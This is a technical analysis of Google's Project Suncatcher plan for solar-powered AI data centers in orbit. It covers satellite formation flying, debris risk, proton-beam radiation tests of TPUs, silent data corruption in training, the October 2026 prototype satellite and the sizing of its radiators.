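The test reached only a twelfth of the 9.6 terabits per second that Google wants from a single beam, and it exceeded one terabit per second only if both directions are added together. It also covered far less than a kilometer and used equipment on a bench, whereas satellites vibrate, bend slightly as they heat and cool, and move relative to each other. Gaalema and colleagues still take the result as confirmation that links of more than a terabit per second are feasible at distances of about a kilometer.

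Distance is probably the easier problem, since theory predicts that nearly all the light will still arrive. Aiming 16 narrow beams at a moving satellite is harder, and a bench test of one link provides little evidence that it will work.

### How the satellites stay together

Keeping satellites close together in orbit is harder than putting them there, because the time a satellite takes to circle the Earth depends on the size of its orbit. A satellite in a circular orbit 100 meters higher than its neighbor's would take slightly longer to complete each lap. It would fall about 940 meters behind per lap and leave the cluster within two orbits.

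In Google's design, all the satellites' orbits are the same size, but most are very slightly elliptical. A satellite at the edge of the cluster rises 500 meters above the central satellite and sinks 500 meters below it half a lap later. Its average height is the same as the central satellite's, so the two finish each lap at the same time.

During the lap, the outer satellite seems to circle the central one. When it is low it moves faster and pulls ahead, and when it is high it slows down and drops back. Its angular speed varies with the inverse square of its distance from the Earth's center, so coming closer by one part in a million makes it faster by two parts in a million. This factor of two makes its path twice as long as it is high. If *A* is the largest difference in height and θ is the angle the satellite has traveled since its lowest point, then:

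- height relative to the center = −*A* cos θ
- distance ahead of the center = 2*A* sin θ

For the outermost satellites, *A* is 500 meters, so they move up to 1,000 meters ahead and behind. Satellites closer in trace smaller ellipses with the same 2:1 shape. The cluster has 81 satellites because that is how many fit into the largest ellipse when spaced 200 meters apart along the direction of flight and 100 meters apart in height. As the satellites circle, the distance between neighbors that were 100 meters apart grows to 200 meters and then shrinks back.

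All 81 satellites fly in one plane, which roughly faces the Sun, so they don't block one another's light. The Earth still blocks sunlight during the yearly eclipse season. Because the satellites all enter its shadow at almost the same time, Google can't move work from dark satellites to sunlit ones in the cluster.

### The Earth's bulge and the thin air

If the Earth were a perfect sphere and nothing else disturbed the satellites, the pattern would repeat forever without any fuel. Google relies on the pull of the Earth's bulge at the equator to keep the orbit in line with the Sun, but that pull differs slightly from one satellite to another and gradually distorts the cluster.

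Most of this distortion is predictable, so the designers can allow for it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that changing the shape of the ellipse from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 reduces the drift to less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center. A satellite at the edge would therefore have to change its speed by less than 15 meters per second over five years. With a typical ion thruster, that would take about a kilogram of propellant per tonne of satellite.

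Google's researchers call this calculation simplistic, and it leaves out the drag of the thin air at 650 kilometers. Drag slows identical satellites equally as long as they all face the same way. But the density of the air changes with the Sun's activity, which is hard to predict, and a satellite that turns its panels differently will slow at a different rate. Each satellite would need to know its position precisely and make frequent small corrections.

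Google suggests planning these corrections with a method borrowed from the training of AI models. A computer simulates the whole cluster, measures how far it strays from the desired arrangement, and works backward to find which changes in thrust would reduce the error. The flight-dynamics software company a.i. solutions has also simulated Google's formation. This is a useful check of the geometry, but the sensors and thrusters need to be tested in space.

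### Room for more satellites

Pénot and Balakrishnan, two engineers at MIT, found that Google's arrangement wastes a lot of space. They fit 367 satellites, more than four times as many, under the same limits: satellites must be at least 100 meters apart and within a kilometer of the center.

They did this by tilting the cluster by 60 degrees. Each satellite then swings sideways as well as up and down, and its path around the center becomes a circle. The whole cluster turns like a rigid wheel, so the distances between satellites stay constant. The satellites can fill the disk in a honeycomb pattern, which is the densest way to pack a flat surface. Constant distances should also make it easier to keep the lasers on target.

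A drawback of the tilt is that satellites can shade each other if they are more than about 19 meters in radius, compared with 50 meters in Google's flat design. A rack-sized satellite with 680 square meters of panels would fit within either limit if the panels formed a disk about 15 meters in radius, but a long, narrow panel might not. The two engineers also tried stacking several layers of satellites. This arrangement is the best only in clusters wider than Google's, and its satellites start to shade each other at a radius of 3 meters.

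More satellites also need a better network. If each one connects only to its neighbors, data must pass through many satellites to cross the cluster, and the links near the center become congested. Data centers on the ground solve this with switches, machines that only direct traffic. Pénot and Balakrishnan show that some satellites could do the same job, but these would carry few AI chips or none. In one network they describe, each switching satellite would have up to 12 laser links, and 216 of the 396 satellites would be left for computing. The gain from packing satellites more tightly could therefore be closer to twofold or threefold than fourfold. Google's 81 satellites may also need some switches.

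### Debris and dead satellites

The space scientist Akhavan-Tafti (2025) writes in *Google's plan to put data centers in the sky* that sun-synchronous orbits are the most crowded part of low Earth orbit. The US Space Force tracks more than 40,000 objects larger than a softball, but these are less than 1 percent of the objects that could destroy a satellite. According to Michigan Engineering's *Frontier No More?*, NASA received about 20,000 collision warnings a month in the first half of 2025, four times as many as in 2020. Most of the million satellites that SpaceX now has permission to launch would fly higher than Google's, and any that failed there would eventually sink through Google's altitude.

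The 81 satellites travel in nearly the same direction at nearly the same speed, so neighbors move past each other at only 10 to 20 centimeters per second. A bump at that speed could break a solar panel or a laser, but it wouldn't shatter a satellite. Akhavan-Tafti compares the cluster to 81 cars racing at 17,500 miles per hour with barely room to brake, which exaggerates the danger the satellites pose to one another.

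Debris from elsewhere is much more dangerous because it can cross a sun-synchronous orbit at about 10 kilometers per second. At that speed, a 20-gram fragment has as much energy as a one-tonne car traveling at 160 kilometers per hour. Akhavan-Tafti warns that a single impact could throw one satellite into its neighbors and start a chain reaction that destroys the whole cluster.

A rough calculation suggests that a breakup is more likely to damage several satellites than to destroy them all. If it sent 1,000 fragments evenly in all directions, about five would hit a neighbor 100 meters away whose 680 square meters of panels faced the breakup. In Google's flat formation, the panels would be closer to edge-on to neighboring satellites, so fewer fragments would hit. But most satellites have several close neighbors, and a hit could break up one of those too. The remaining fragments would also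 endanger other operators' satellites. The Federation of American Scientists notes that debris from such collisions can spread to orbits hundreds of kilometers higher and lower.

The cluster can avoid objects large enough to track. Starlink's satellites made 144,404 avoidance maneuvers in the first half of 2025, or about one per satellite every nine or ten days. Google's cluster would probably have to move more often because it is two kilometers wide. The satellites could keep their formation if all 81 fired their thrusters in the same way at the same time. Akhavan-Tafti points out that the current design has no system for coordinating this or for detecting the smaller debris that ground radar misses.

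A satellite that lost control would endanger the others in the cluster. It would stay on its usual path at first, since the formation doesn't depend on constant thrust, and then start to drift. If all the drift that Google's estimate allows at the edge of the cluster were along the direction of flight, the satellite would move 100 meters in about seven hours. Drag could move it faster if it began to tumble, because its Sun-facing panels would no longer stay edge-on to the air. The operators would probably have hours to move neighboring satellites aside, but would have to keep doing so until the dead satellite left the cluster.

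In a flat formation, a satellite drifting forward or backward can run straight into others. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention a partial remedy: making each satellite also swing sideways, so that a drifting one is more likely to pass beside its neighbors. Pénot and Balakrishnan's tilted cluster has this sideways motion, though they chose it to fit in more satellites.

Running many clusters would also create a risk of collisions between them. *Coverage and Rate Analysis of Follower-Based LEO Satellite Networks* (2026), a study of communications satellites that fly in groups, says collisions are hard to avoid where the orbits of two groups cross. Google could reduce this risk by placing its clusters one behind another in the same orbit. A hundred evenly spaced clusters would be about 440 kilometers apart.

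### Links to the ground

Radio would be enough for a first project, but a full-scale data center would also need lasers to the ground, which clouds can block.

In 2023 NASA's TBIRD mission sent data from low orbit to the ground by laser at 200 gigabits per second, a fiftieth of the rate Google wants for one link between satellites. Such a laser could transfer 7.5 terabytes in a five-minute pass, so a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) would take more than 130 passes under clear skies. The cluster would therefore be best suited to text conversations and long training jobs on data already on board.

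The dawn-dusk orbit makes users harder to reach. Over most of the world, the satellites pass overhead only around sunrise and sunset. At noon on the equator, the nearest part of their orbit is a quarter of the way around the Earth. A signal would have to travel about 11,000 kilometers, relayed by other satellites, which takes 37 milliseconds each way. That delay is acceptable for a chatbot, but Google would need the relay satellites.

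Wang and colleagues propose a separate network to relay the traffic. In their example, 640 satellites at 500 kilometers connect users to 20 computing clusters, and each cluster has a few gateway satellites that receive requests and distribute the work. Google might pay SpaceX to relay its traffic through Starlink.

### Repair without technicians

The number of spare chips Google would have to launch depends on how often chips fail. If 3 percent failed each year, for example, about 14 percent would have failed after five years, and Google would have to launch roughly a sixth more chips than it needed. The spares would be expensive but add little weight, because they use no power until another chip fails and so need no extra solar panels or radiators.

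Spare chips don't help if a satellite loses its power supply, cooling or lasers. The cluster would have to run without that satellite until Google launched a replacement. Inference can often continue on the other satellites, but one missing satellite can hold up training on all the rest. However, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point to research on training methods in which groups of chips communicate less often and cope better with interruptions. Those methods would also reduce the need for links of 10 terabits per second, which is one of the main reasons to fly the satellites so close together.

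### The test with two satellites

Google originally planned to test laser links between satellites with two prototypes by early 2027. Planet, which is building and operating the prototypes, said they would fly "in tandem with high bandwidth cross link communications". *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the prototype launched in October 2026 tests how the chips withstand spaceflight. That prototype flew without a second one, so Google has not yet tried a laser link between two Suncatcher satellites in space.

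Neither company appears to have announced a new date for that test. A second satellite could join the first, but it would have to match the first one's orbit very closely, so launching a new pair together might be simpler.

Two satellites would be enough to test the most uncertain part of the link, which is keeping narrow beams on target while both ends move. Google could also measure how much fuel they need to stay a few hundred meters apart despite air drag. A test at several kilometers or at 100 gigabits per second would reveal much less, because existing satellite lasers already reach that speed over far greater distances. Google could not test the crowding and network problems of a full cluster until it had many more satellites in orbit.

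## The proton-beam test of Google's chips

Google wants to fly the same TPUs it uses in its data centers on the ground. Satellite builders can instead buy radiation-hardened chips, whose circuits resist particles from space. Starlink satellites carry some, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), but hardened chips are expensive, slower, and made with technology that is several generations old. That rules them out for an orbital data center that has to compete on cost.

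Before announcing Suncatcher, Google's researchers therefore put Trillium, an ordinary TPU, in a proton beam. The chip survived far more radiation than it would receive in five years in orbit, but the radiation caused enough errors to interfere with a large training job.

### Slow damage and sudden faults

A satellite in low orbit is exposed to cosmic rays from beyond the solar system, particles from the Sun, and protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field. When these particles pass through a chip, they knock electrons loose. Some of the resulting charge stays in the thin insulating layers of the transistors and builds up over the years, until the transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage.

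Engineers measure this exposure in rads. One rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram of material, in this case silicon. The damage comes from the trapped charge rather than from heat, as 750 rad would warm a chip by only about a hundredth of a degree.

A single particle can also cause a fault immediately, by leaving a dense track of charge that flips a stored bit or disturbs a calculation. The chip usually works correctly afterward, but the wrong number may already have spread. According to *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a design for a fault-tolerant AI chip, individual bits have become less vulnerable as transistors have shrunk, but AI chips have so many more bits that the total error rate rises. A fault in a shared part, such as the scheduler that hands out work, can affect many arithmetic units at once.

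### In the beam

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran the test at the University of California, Davis, where a cyclotron accelerates protons to 67 million electronvolts (MeV). The beam was 8 centimeters wide and covered the whole TPU package, including its high-bandwidth memory. They also tested the host, the AMD server that feeds data to the TPU. The TPU needed its main heatsink to run at full power, so they aimed the beam from below, through the server's chassis, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board.

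The researchers used three kinds of software. One wrote patterns to the memory, read them back and logged any errors. Another exercised the arithmetic units while using little memory. The third ran a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots. The arithmetic and transformer tests stopped at the first significant error, so the researchers could measure the dose needed to cause one.

The researchers expect a chip behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum to receive about 150 rad a year in Google's orbit, or 750 over a five-year mission. In a minute, the beam delivered between 2 rad, equivalent to about five days in orbit, and almost seven years' worth.

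That much shielding would weigh 27 kilograms per square meter if made of aluminum. A box one meter on each side would need about 160 kilograms, so Google has a reason to pack its chips closely.

### What the chips survived

The memory was the first part to show irregularities, starting at 2,000 rad, or about 13 years' worth of radiation in orbit. The other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rad on one chip, equivalent to a century in orbit. The researchers found no permanent failure caused by accumulated dose.

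This is a comfortable margin for a five-year satellite, but it depends on the shielding and the low orbit. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026), a paper on computing networks that span several orbits, gives a requirement of 10,000 to 100,000 rad for electronics that must last for years, which Trillium's memory would not meet.

Sudden faults were much more common than lasting damage:

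| Fault | Average dose per fault | Expected number per year in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 17 rad | 8.8 per chip |
| Memory error that the chip detects but can't correct | 44 rad | 3.4 per chip |
| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rad | 0.03 per chip |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rad | 0.33 per host |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rad | 0.38 per host |

Silent corruption occurred about once every 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the program. At one error per 17 rad, about 130 million protons passed through each square centimeter of the chip for each error. The memory figure is an average over 203 errors, so it is probably close to the true rate for this beam.

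### What the beam left out

Conditions in orbit differ from those in the beam. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the usual way to calculate a fault rate. Leaving out the particles' direction, it is:

fault rate = number of chips × ∫ Φ(*E*) σ(*E*) d*E*

Here Φ(*E*) is the flow of particles with energy *E* behind the shielding, and σ(*E*) is the chip's cross-section, or effective target area, for those particles. For silent corruption, Google measured a cross-section of 6 to 9 billionths of a square centimeter. But it used only one beam, whose protons had lost varying amounts of energy in the hardware before reaching the chip. It then estimated the rate in orbit from the faults per rad. This works only if a rad in orbit causes as many faults as a rad in the beam, which isn't guaranteed, because slow protons deposit more energy than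 fast ones.

The test also used no heavy ions. They make up a small part of cosmic rays, but each deposits far more energy along its path than a proton does. A heavy ion is more likely to flip several bits at once or cause a latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that can destroy it unless the power is cut quickly.

Even a proton test could have missed rare fatal faults. If one chip survives 15,000 rad, we can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only fatal-fault rates above one per 5,000 rad. At that rate, 3 percent of the chips would fail each year in orbit.

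The researchers also could not count the memory errors that the chip corrected, because its firmware reports them only above a threshold set by the manufacturer. A count would have shown how close the memory's error correction was to its limit.

The yearly average also hides large variations. Errors will come in bursts because, as Turyshev points out, radiation depends on the solar cycle and on passes through the South Atlantic Anomaly, where the inner Van Allen belt comes closest to the Earth.

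Results from other AI chips can't fill these gaps. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) cites earlier work that found Google's Edge TPU, a much smaller chip for devices, suitable only for short missions in low orbit. An Nvidia H100, the kind of GPU used in data centers, has trained a small language model in space, according to *Space-CIM* (2026). It flew on a Starcloud satellite meant mainly to test whether such a chip can work reliably there, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. One successful training job shows that the chip can run in orbit, but not how often it makes mistakes. Google could count errors on its own prototype, whose four TPUs should produce about 35 silent corruptions a year at the rate measured in the beam.

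### One failure in three million answers

For inference, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate about one failure per 3 million uses of the model, assuming one use per second. The arithmetic is simple:

- 150 rad a year ÷ 17 rad per corruption ≈ 8.8 corruptions per chip per year
- 31.5 million seconds a year ÷ 8.8 ≈ one corruption every 3.6 million seconds

The share of answers affected depends on how much chip time each one takes. An answer that kept eight chips busy for ten seconds would use 80 seconds of chip time, and a corruption would occur during about one in 45,000 such answers. Many of those corruptions would be too small to change the text. This rate is probably acceptable for a chatbot, which makes mistakes far more often for other reasons.

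The estimate also assumes that each corruption spoils only one answer. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) report an exception. They exposed a small AI accelerator to protons while it sorted pictures into ten classes. In one run it classified 61 pictures correctly and then labeled the next 39 "bird", although none of them showed a bird. The answers kept arriving at the normal speed, and the system log, memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. The observed run of errors ended with a scheduled reload of the accelerator.

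The accelerator was a reprogrammable chip whose main memory had no error correction, so a TPU may not fail in the same way. But if a corruption did persist for an hour in a TPU producing one answer a second, it could spoil 3,600 answers, and the failure rate would be about one in 1,000. Google could limit this by regularly reloading the model and testing it with questions that have known answers.

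Memon and colleagues also saw the system stop seven times. Restarting a program or rebooting the board was enough in six cases, but the seventh required a power cycle. A satellite would need a reliable way to cycle the power remotely.

### Ten errors an hour

Training uses many chips on one job, so their errors add up. At 8.8 silent corruptions per chip per year, 10,000 chips would have 88,000 a year, or about ten an hour. If it used as much power per chip as SpaceX's Colossus 1, Google's 81-satellite cluster would hold about 7,000 chips and have seven silent corruptions an hour.

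Silent corruption also happens on the ground, mostly because of defective hardware. In *Gemini* (2023), its report on an earlier family of models, Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Ten cases an hour would be about 1,700 to 3,400 times as often, though Google may have trained Gemini on a different number of chips.

Errors matter more when training a model than when using it to answer questions, because they can outlast the original calculation. The chips combine their corrections to the model after every step, so a badly wrong number from one chip reaches every copy. A corrupted chatbot answer normally affects one user and does not persist.

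Most errors do little harm, however. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. At worst, the errors changed the correction made to the model in a single training step by about 5 percent. The models trained on faulty machines slowly diverged from those trained on healthy ones but performed about as well on their training data. But during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, some faulty machines caused sudden jumps in error that sometimes ruined the model.

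*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) examined which errors are harmful by deliberately flipping bits while training small language models. Computers store these models' numbers in a form of scientific notation, and only flips in the exponent, which sets a number's size, had a measurable effect. Most of the damage came from faults that occurred while the chip was calculating corrections to the model, rather than while it was using the model to make a prediction.

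When the researchers concentrated on the most harmful faults, each one set training back 30 to 40 steps on average. If a step took ten seconds, a cluster would complete 360 steps an hour, and ten such faults in that hour would set it back 300 to 400 steps, so the job would hardly advance. This is close to a worst case, because most particle strikes would hit less sensitive places and many of the simulated faults lasted for several steps. Still, Google could not ignore silent errors in a large training job. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that the effect of these errors on training needs further study.

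### Catching and undoing the errors

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each piece of data. The most common type can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but three or more may go undetected. Trillium's memory already has error correction, so the faults at 44 rad are the ones it could not repair. Error correction in memory also can't fix mistakes made during a calculation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced most of the silent corruption to the chip's logic and the small memories beside it.

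Checksums can protect some calculations from errors. Before multiplying two matrices, the chip adds a row or column containing the sums of the others. If the sums no longer match afterward, an error has occurred. The extra arithmetic slows the job, and the checksums cover only part of it. Ma and colleagues had little success with this method on their faulty machines, probably because the defects were outside the units that multiply matrices.

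Running every calculation twice and comparing the results would catch far more errors, but it would halve the useful capacity. To make up for that, Google would need twice as many chips, and in orbit it would also have to launch twice the solar panels and radiators.

Altenbernd and colleagues propose a program that repeats a training step only when the size of the changes to the model suddenly jumps. It slowed training by about 1 percent and restored the damaged models to the quality of the undamaged ones. At ten errors an hour and ten seconds a step, repeating every affected step would add less than another 3 percent to training time. The largest model they tested had 1.3 billion parameters and ran on a single GPU, so the method still needs to be tested on thousands of chips. It would also miss the small errors that cause a model to drift.

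Replacing faulty machines, a standard remedy on the ground, would help little against radiation in orbit. Google did this for Gemini, repeating calculations to find the faulty machines and keeping spares ready. Radiation strikes healthy chips at random, so removing the chip that produced the last error would not prevent the next one.

Detected memory errors need a different remedy, because they stop the job. With 10,000 chips, one would occur about every 15 minutes. Operators deal with such interruptions by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training, and restarting from the latest one. Frequent saving wastes time, but so does repeating the work lost since the last save. The interval that wastes the least is approximately:

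best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving took ten seconds, the cluster should save slightly more often than every two and a half minutes. It would lose about 15 percent of its time to saving and repeated work, plus the time to restart. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on data storage. At that rate, about one every three hours, the same calculation gives a loss of about 4 percent.

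An orbital data center would need some system of this kind even without radiation. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a satellite test showing that heat can also interrupt a long AI job, which then has to resume from a saved state.

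## The prototype satellite launched in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, a SpaceX Falcon 9 carried four of Google's TPUs into orbit from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, in a satellite about the size of a refrigerator. According to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), Google wants the satellite to work for a year. Travis Beals, who leads Project Suncatcher, called it "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space. The earlier proton beam test exposed Google's chips only to radiation, while the chips on the satellite also have to withstand the launch, a vacuum and large swings in temperature, and run on very little power.

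Planet built the satellite with Google and operates it. The company's main business is photographing the Earth, and it runs more than 200 satellites, according to Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026). Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) reports that Planet also saw powerful computing in orbit as part of its own plans for Owl, its next series of imaging satellites.

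The satellite flew without the second prototype that Planet had planned to launch with it. Google now plans to launch a linked pair in 2027.

### The ride up

The trip to low orbit takes about ten minutes. Rojas writes that a satellite experiences up to 10 times the force of gravity on the way, and that individual components can experience 50 to 100 times. Components experience more partly because circuit boards flex. If the rocket's vibration matches a board's natural frequency, the middle of the board shakes much harder than the satellite around it, and the solder joints under a heavy chip can crack. Servers on the ground are full of tall heat sinks, plug-in modules and long connectors, which Li and colleagues point out are a bad idea under launch loads.

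Before the launch, engineers shook the satellite along all three axes at the frequencies expected during launch and tested it in a vacuum chamber that simulates the temperatures of space. By the day after the launch, Google had contacted the satellite and found it operating as expected, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). Testing its systems took about three more weeks.

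Information Age gives the satellite's altitude as 800 kilometers. That would be surprising, because SpaceX's Transporter flights usually release satellites at 500 to 600 kilometers, and Google's cluster design assumes 650. The altitude matters for the radiation test because, at these altitudes, a higher orbit exposes the satellite to more trapped protons.

### A haiku over Svalbard

In the last week of October, Google sent the satellite a prompt as it passed over a ground station. Gemma 4, an AI model that Google lets anyone download, wrote a haiku on board, and the satellite sent it down while flying over the Norwegian islands of Svalbard: "Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core." *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report in The Register that the prompt asked for a haiku written as a TPU orbiting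 the Earth. The team then tried limericks and asked the satellite to report on its own systems.

Beals (2026), in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called this the project's "Hello World" milestone, after the tiny program that programmers traditionally use to check that a new system works at all. The comparison is a good one because, to return the poem, the satellite had to receive the prompt, start a TPU and its host computer, load the model into memory, generate the text and transmit it.

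The poem is much weaker evidence about how well the chip works, because it is only about 70 characters long and the smallest versions of Gemma can run on a phone. Nobody can check a haiku for errors either, because a particle that flipped a bit during the calculation might have produced a different poem that was just as good. A better test would run the same prompt on an identical TPU on the ground, with random word choice switched off on both, and compare the results number by number. Li and colleagues kept a matching copy of their own satellite on the ground for such comparisons.

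The prototype's solar panels generate up to 1 kilowatt, a millionth of what a one-gigawatt data center uses. The prototype can't compute continuously, and it has no second satellite to exchange data with. Information Age nevertheless begins its article by saying that Google has "confirmed the viability" of large-scale AI data centers in space.

Beals told NPR that he did not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on the ground within five years. Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks much of the technology has been proven in research. But he said upkeep in orbit could be 10 or even 100 times as costly and complex, so there would have to be "a big payoff".

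### Why the chips stop after 15 or 20 minutes

On the day of the launch, NPR reported that the chips would run for 15 minutes at a time because of limits on managing their heat. Four weeks later, TechCrunch attributed the limit to power instead, according to Stanciuc's summary. The satellite generates at most 1 kilowatt, so it can run only one of its four TPUs at a time, for about 20 minutes.

Both explanations can be right. A power shortage explains why three of the chips have to stay off, since the satellite also has to run the host computer, the radio and its other systems. But it doesn't by itself explain the time limit. If the solar panels could fully supply one TPU, that chip could run for as long as the satellite was in sunlight, which in this orbit is almost always. Something must therefore build up or run down during the 20 minutes that the chip is on.

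If the radiators can't get rid of heat as fast as the chip produces it, the satellite gets warmer. A kilowatt for 20 minutes is 1.2 million joules, enough to warm 40 kilograms of aluminum by about 33°C. The satellite could therefore store much of the heat from a short run in its own structure and radiate it away afterward. This would let Google save weight by using smaller radiators. Beals told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest components on board.

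A battery could also run down if a TPU and its host need more power than the panels supply, and it would then have to recharge. Stanciuc cites a post on X in which Omar Sanseviero, of Google DeepMind's Gemma team, mentioned that stored solar energy had powered the model. Supplying an extra half a kilowatt for 20 minutes would take about 170 watt-hours, which roughly a kilogram of lithium-ion cells can hold. That fits NPR's statement that the satellite doesn't need heavy batteries.

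Most likely, power limits the number of chips, and heat, perhaps together with the battery, limits how long they run. Google could settle the question by publishing the temperature and battery charge during a run. The length of the pause between runs matters just as much, but neither NPR nor Stanciuc gives it. A chip would be busy about a fifth of the time with one 20-minute run per orbit, but little more than 1 percent of the time with one run a day.

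Li and colleagues measured both limits on BUPT-1, a much smaller satellite from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. It carried two small AI accelerators attached to the same aluminum surface. The surface took about nine hours to reach its 30°C limit when one accelerator ran alone at full load, but only about 40 minutes when both ran. The operating system stopped the first job after about 50 minutes, and the satellite switched off the second accelerator after about 110 minutes.

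When BUPT-1 computed for several days in a row, its battery discharged to an average depth of about 35 percent. The design limit is 30 percent, and exceeding it shortens the battery's life. Over months of operation, overheating stopped jobs twice, and the researchers saw no errors from radiation.

A long job can be split across several short runs if the program saves its progress. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had an AI model analyze images on their satellites, using a program that regularly saved its partial results. In one case the satellite cut the power twice before the model had finished, and each time the program resumed where it had left off. It completed most of its requests, while an ordinary program that restarted from the beginning completed none. Google could use the same approach for jobs longer than 20 minutes, though it wouldn't help a user waiting for a quick answer.

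### How much radiator a data center needs

Some people argue that orbital data centers are impossible because a vacuum insulates, as it does in a thermos flask. But the infrared light from a radiator can cross a vacuum, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount of heat that it carries away:

heat per square meter = ε × σ × *T*⁴

*T* is the temperature in kelvins, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and is about 0.9 for good radiator coatings.

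At 60°C, or 333 kelvins, such a panel sheds about 630 watts per square meter from each side. If both sides can radiate freely, 100 kilowatts of computing needs about 80 square meters of panel. Because of the fourth power, a modest change in temperature makes a big difference:

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter of each side | Two-sided panel needed for 100 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
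| 20°C | 377 watts | 133 square meters |
| 40°C | 491 watts | 102 square meters |
| 60°C | 629 watts | 80 square meters |
| 80°C | 794 watts | 63 square meters |

Generating the same 100 kilowatts would take a solar array more than four times the size of the radiator. In their cost analysis, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that solar cells turn 22 percent of sunlight into electricity and cover 90 percent of the panel. Each square meter receives 1,361 watts of sunlight and produces 1,361 × 0.22 × 0.9, or about 270 watts. At that rate, 100 kilowatts requires about 370 square meters.

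This calculation ignores the heat that the radiator absorbs. The solar panels always face the Sun, so radiators mounted at right angles to them stay edge-on to it and receive almost no direct sunlight. They still absorb heat from the Earth, which fills much of the view from low orbit and gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter of its surface. At 650 kilometers, a radiator that also stays edge-on to the Earth would absorb roughly 50 watts per square meter on each side, so its area would have to increase from 80 to about 87 square meters. A radiator that faced the Sun would absorb much more, about 270 watts per square meter even with a white coating that absorbs only a fifth of sunlight.

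Turyshev's figure of 300 square meters of radiator for a 120-kilowatt rack is about three times what the ideal calculation gives. That is 400 watts per square meter of radiator, which is realistic if the radiator can use only one side or has to run cooler. It would still be less than half the size of the solar panels for the same rack, which he puts at 680 square meters.

Cooling therefore doesn't rule out orbital data centers. If a satellite can carry enough solar panels, it should also be able to carry enough radiators, though they add weight. At 5 kilograms per square meter, for example, 80 square meters of radiators would weigh 400 kilograms, not counting the pipes and coolant.

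Flying the satellites close together barely affects cooling. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention that satellites in a dense formation could block one another's outgoing heat. But a neighbor 100 meters away takes up very little of the sky. Even a 95-square-meter radiator pointed straight at the satellite from that distance would add less than 2 watts of heat per square meter.

By the same law, the prototype would need only 0.8 square meters of two-sided radiator to shed a kilowatt at 60°C, and a satellite the size of a refrigerator has room for that. If heat stops the chips after 15 minutes, the cause must be the satellite's design. Google and Planet may have saved weight on the radiators, or heat may not reach the radiators fast enough.

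### From the chip to the panel

Information Age attributes the pauses to the gap between the heat TPUs can give off, more than 100,000 watts per square meter, and the heat radiators can shed, about 300. But a radiator can be hundreds of times as large as the chip, so it doesn't have to match the chip's heat per square meter. The difficulty is spreading the heat from a chip the size of a large postage stamp across that area.

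An 8-square-centimeter chip that gives off 500 watts would need about 0.4 square meters of two-sided radiator at 60°C, which is 500 times the chip's area. To carry that heat to a radiator one meter away with a temperature drop of no more than 20°C, a solid aluminum bar would have to be about 35 centimeters wide and 35 centimeters thick. It would weigh more than 300 kilograms.

Engineers avoid this with heat pipes, sealed tubes containing a little liquid, often ammonia on spacecraft. The liquid evaporates at the hot end, the vapor flows to the cold end and condenses, and a porous lining draws the liquid back, much as a paper towel soaks up water. Evaporation absorbs so much heat that about half a gram of ammonia per second can carry 500 watts. A heat pipe has no pump that could fail, and it works well in weightlessness.

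A single heat pipe can carry a limited amount of heat over a limited distance, so a rack of chips may also need pumped loops, which push coolant past the chips and through the radiators, as in a car. According to Information Age, the prototype uses both methods. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues would prefer passive cooling, such as heat pipes, for reliability. A puncture is also less serious in a heat pipe because it disables only that pipe, while a leak can drain an entire pumped loop.

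The International Space Station is the best evidence that pumped cooling works at nearly this scale. Its external ammonia loops can carry away about 70 kilowatts and have done so for many years. But pumps failed in 2010 and 2013, and astronauts had to replace them on spacewalks. An orbital data center would need spare pumps and valves that work without human help.

The temperature also drops at each step between the chip and the radiator, as heat crosses the chip's package, a layer of thermal paste or metal, the wall of the heat pipe and the panel. If the chip must stay below 90°C and the total drop is 30 degrees, the radiator can run at 60°C. If the drop is 50 degrees, the radiator runs at 40°C and has to be more than a quarter larger. Better contact between a chip and its heat pipe can therefore reduce the radiator's area by many square meters.

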